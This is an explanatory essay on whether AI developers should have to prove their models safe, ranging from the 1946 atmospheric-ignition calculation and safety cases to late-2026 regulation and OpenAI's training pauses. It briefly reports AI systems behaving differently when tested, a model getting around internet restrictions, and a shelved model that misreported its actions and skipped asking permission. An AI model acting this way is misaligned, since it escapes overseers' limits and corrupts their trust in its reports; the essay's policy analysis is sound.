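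Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who directed the physics research. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, another physicist, soon found that Teller had underestimated how quickly the hot gas would radiate its energy away. Bethe later insisted that the danger had never been real.

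In their 1946 report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that the gas would gain and lose at different temperatures, using assumptions that exaggerated the gain. In the worst case, at around 100 billion degrees, the gas still lost about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. An atomic bomb doesn't get anywhere near that hot, and the margin was much wider at lower temperatures. Even so, they called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

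Both camps can use this story. Homeland Security Newswire cites it as an example of scientists investigating an alarming hypothesis until the evidence could support a decision, and says people who make extraordinary claims about AI should meet the same standard. Doomers can point out that Teller's colleagues checked his idea without waiting for such evidence, and that Compton was apparently willing to stop at odds far below any doomer's estimate for AI.

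But the physicists who judged the bomb safe were also building it, in secret and during a war, and nobody outside the project had a say. They exploded the first one in July 1945, a year before the date of the written report.

The Manhattan Project physicists could answer whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere because the question concerned one mechanism that obeyed known laws. They didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, but they could assume the worst and calculate whether the fire would still go out. Studying the air also didn't change how it behaved.

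A developer can assume the worst about a model's goals and try to show that the model still couldn't do serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. It works only for models too weak to cause a catastrophe. For a more capable model, the developer has to show that safeguards will hold or that the model won't try to cause one, and no known calculation can prove either. A capable model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

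### When the calculation may be wrong

In a 2010 paper, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a very small calculated risk can be misleading, because the calculation itself may contain a mistake. They were writing about fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. If A means that the argument for safety is sound, the true probability of disaster is

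P(disaster) = P(disaster if A) × P(A) + P(disaster if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The chance that the calculation is flawed and disaster follows is then one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Making the calculation more precise would hardly help. It would be more useful to look for a flaw, or to find a second argument that doesn't depend on the first.

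Bomb designers did make such a mistake in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

A skeptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million must therefore be extremely sure of his reasoning as well as his conclusion. But the formula doesn't make the risk large, because a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. Someone still has to estimate the chance of disaster if the argument fails. For the fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, that chance was probably tiny, because meteors had heated the air for billions of years without igniting it, though not to the temperature of a bomb. The formula also applies to Yampolskiy, whose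 99.99% estimate of extinction leaves only a 1 in 10,000 chance that he has made a mistake and humanity survives.

### The case for making developers prove safety

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that might be serious or irreversible. Under the strong version, whoever wants to do something dangerous must first show that it is acceptable.

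American law has placed the burden of proof differently for drugs and chemicals. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos after ten years of work, and two years later a court threw out most of the ban because the agency hadn't justified it well enough. A drug company, by contrast, has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking a company for better evidence about the sedative thalidomide, without having to prove that it was harmful. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

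AI developers are best placed to produce the evidence because they have the models, the training records and most of the experts. They also profit if things go well, while everyone shares the danger. For ordinary harms, society can let a company go ahead and make it pay for the damage afterward. No court could make a company pay after extinction, so whatever proof people want has to come before development goes ahead.

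The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, applies the strong version. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. AI pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Signatories don't have to agree on a P(doom) or even think extinction is likely. But the statement doesn't say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, and a few dozen determined critics might be able to prevent one forever.

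A safety case is a more practical demand. Buhl and colleagues use the term for a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer starts by assuming the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise. A company that has followed the rules and run every recommended test must still explain why the results mean the risk is acceptable.

Safety cases spread through the energy, chemical and transport industries after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s showed that companies could obey detailed design rules without thinking hard about what might go wrong. Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case might look like for an AI model. In their example, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of an event that kills everyone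 works out at about 1% a year, 100,000 times that threshold.

No company could show from experience that it had met a standard of less than a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster per year. After n years without a disaster, one can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below about 3/n, so a company would need some 30 million disaster-free years. It has to rely on argument instead, and Ord and his colleagues point out that the argument itself may be flawed. If a safety case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the yearly risk when it is flawed must be under 1 in 10,000, or the model fails the standard.

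The evidence that safety cases work is also thin. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that few studies have tested this and critics say they create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Engineers had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod, and an official review found it full of errors, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. Specialists in safety assurance also have doubts about safety cases for AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan want to rethink the foundations of these cases.

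OpenAI accepted part of this duty on September 28, 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings surprises. David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, wanted more. He thinks the companies need the layered protections of nuclear plants and busy airports, and that new laws alone won't produce them, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

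### The case against

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on P(doom) at all. They consider three ways to estimate it. The first is to count past cases, but none resemble superintelligence closely enough. The second is to calculate from a tested theory, as the physicists did in 1946, but AI has no such theory. The third is to rely on somebody's judgment, and they think that putting a number on it makes it look more solid than it is.

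A good forecasting record doesn't solve this problem. Forecasts are often judged by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a true chance of one in a million and doesn't happen. A forecaster who gave it 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one who gave the correct figure gets almost none. On an ordinary question, a forecaster who says 70% and is right gets a penalty of 0.09, so a few ordinary questions affect the total score far more than the error on the rare event. Yet the 1% forecast is 10,000 times too high, and under the expected-loss rule it would justify 10,000 times as much spending.

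Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible, and they think restricting AI development fails this test. Their criticism of particular risk estimates is convincing, but it gives less support to their view about restrictions. A government that allows development to continue is also relying on a judgment about the risk, even if the judgment is unstated. If the estimates are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, nobody can be confident in that judgment either.

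Delaying AI development can also lead to deaths. A July 2026 essay in Persuasion, written in reply to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence, argues that the doomers' argument sounds much more plausible when "save humanity" replaces "destroy humanity". AI that could help design a deadly virus might also help develop a vaccine against it, and it might help people deal with asteroids, climate change or the collapse of power grids and supply chains.

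A rough calculation shows when this argument would succeed. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it for a year would mean 6 million more deaths. That is 0.075% of 8 billion, so if we count only people alive now, a year's delay would save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million should therefore oppose the delay, while someone who puts it at 10% should support it if the extra year would remove even a hundredth of that risk. But a delay might not reduce the risk at all, or might increase it by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

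The benefits described in the Persuasion essay may not require superintelligence. A treaty could ban superintelligence and still allow AI that helps to design vaccines. The essay itself supports having independent experts monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. That would put a burden of proof on developers, though a much lighter one than the Statement on Superintelligence would.

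Another objection is that no technology can be proved safe. Nobody could have proved that the first railways or vaccines would never cause a disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong precautionary principle contradicts itself, since regulation also carries risks and would have to pass the same test. A ban on AI might fail that test because it could prevent AI from saving lives.

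Safety cases mostly avoid this objection, because developers have to show only that a system is safe enough, not that it is perfectly safe. The Food and Drug Administration likewise approves drugs with known side effects. But Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous AI systems, so requiring a good safety case for superintelligence would amount to banning it for now. Doomers consider that a strength, since they think no company should build a superintelligence if it can't explain why the system won't kill everyone. Skeptics who think the danger is imaginary see it as a ban with no clear end. OpenAI is close to the doomers on fully autonomous self-improvement. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company wrote that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely".

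### Where the duty lies in late 2026

Developers already have to show something to somebody, but what they have to show varies a lot.

| Arrangement | What a developer must show | To whom | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | how it assessed severe risks, including loss of control, and why it accepts what remains | the European Commission's AI Office | law, with the code as one way to comply |
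| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | a safety framework, risk assessments and serious incidents | the public and the state's emergency office | law |
| White House accord | that its internal controls work | an outside auditor and a committee of its own board | voluntary |
| OpenAI's safety cases | that a training run is safe enough to start or continue | its own leaders, with access for auditors | company policy |

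The European rules come closest to legally requiring developers to justify a model. Developers who follow the code send the AI Office a report before release, and the Commission can restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it. California mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, but they don't need state approval to release a model. In May 2026 OpenAI published a single document explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules. Neither law requires a company to prove that its next model won't contribute to human extinction.

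The federal government has relied on promises. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page with four layers of controls: the company's own monitoring, an internal team to check that monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method. The signatories acknowledged that its measures might later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

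An auditor under the accord checks whether controls work as intended. That is useful, but Buhl and colleagues would say it concerns a process and not an outcome. The accord sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company's monitoring could work exactly as designed while its model remained too dangerous to release.

In December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies added deadlines to the accord. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Their board committees will only "aim" to meet by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

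OpenAI's own rules are stricter than the accord, at least on paper. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the September guidelines, someone outside the training team writes a dissent looking for flaws in the safety case, and the team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. By November 18, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

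Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses money when a run stops. The dissent should help because its writer's job is to find faults, but the writer also works for OpenAI.

Companies have stopped work without being forced to. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again in September after another model got around its internet restrictions. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI had cut off internet access and had AI agents try to break out. The company didn't announce the restart until October 23. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and said they hadn't verified the repairs.

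OpenAI also gave reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra that don't depend on accepting anyone's P(doom). In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz relays that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before going further. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

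In November, OpenAI gave outsiders somewhat more access by signing agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether the company's training encouraged models to work secretly against it, and whether anyone would notice if they did. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but says it falls short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

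A company that stops on its own may lose ground to a competitor, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want common rules and plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. OpenAI has also proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate at each agreed level of capability before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That would put the burden of proof on developers, as the doomers want. The proposal doesn't yet define the first level or what a company would have to show to pass it.
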